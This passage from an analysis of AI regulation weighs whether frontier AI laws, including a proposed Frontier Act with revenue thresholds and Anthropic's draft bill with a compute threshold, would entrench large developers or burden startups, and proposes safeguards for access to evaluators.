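OpenAI replies that the rules should cover only a few rich laboratories. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that a serious framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power". The Frontier Act partly fits this position. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need continuous assessment by licensed evaluators, so the bill's heaviest costs would fall on the companies accused of wanting to shut others out. Large developers below that level would still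 need annual audits.

Amuse on X accepts that a laboratory in a garage would be exempt, but warns that growing challengers would need evaluators just as they became serious competitors, when the established companies might already have hired the best ones. The bill directs a federal watchdog to study the supply of evaluators every year, which Amuse on X argues would be too late. It proposes that evaluators publish their waiting times and give written reasons when a developer fails, and that developers be allowed to take valid test results from one evaluator to another. These protections are inexpensive and would be useful even if nobody intended to exclude rivals.

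Anthropic's position is harder to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors, because McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But Sacks sees the same threshold as a danger to startups. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both claims could be true, because a rule could affect Anthropic more today and still become a barrier to smaller companies in five years. A revenue or spending condition that rises with the market would remove much of that danger.

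Companies can also have an honest commercial reason to want regulation. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, both companies do better when the law prevents either from cutting its safety work. A developer that already pays for good safeguards would like its competitors to pay for them too. The critics also have interests, since a16z invests in startups that would gain from lighter rules.

A company's motives are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular rule is good. It is more useful to ask whom the rule covers, how much of its cost is fixed, and what the company would get in return. For example, Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. If the federal duties were weaker than the state ones, a large developer could benefit from that exchange without shutting out any rivals.
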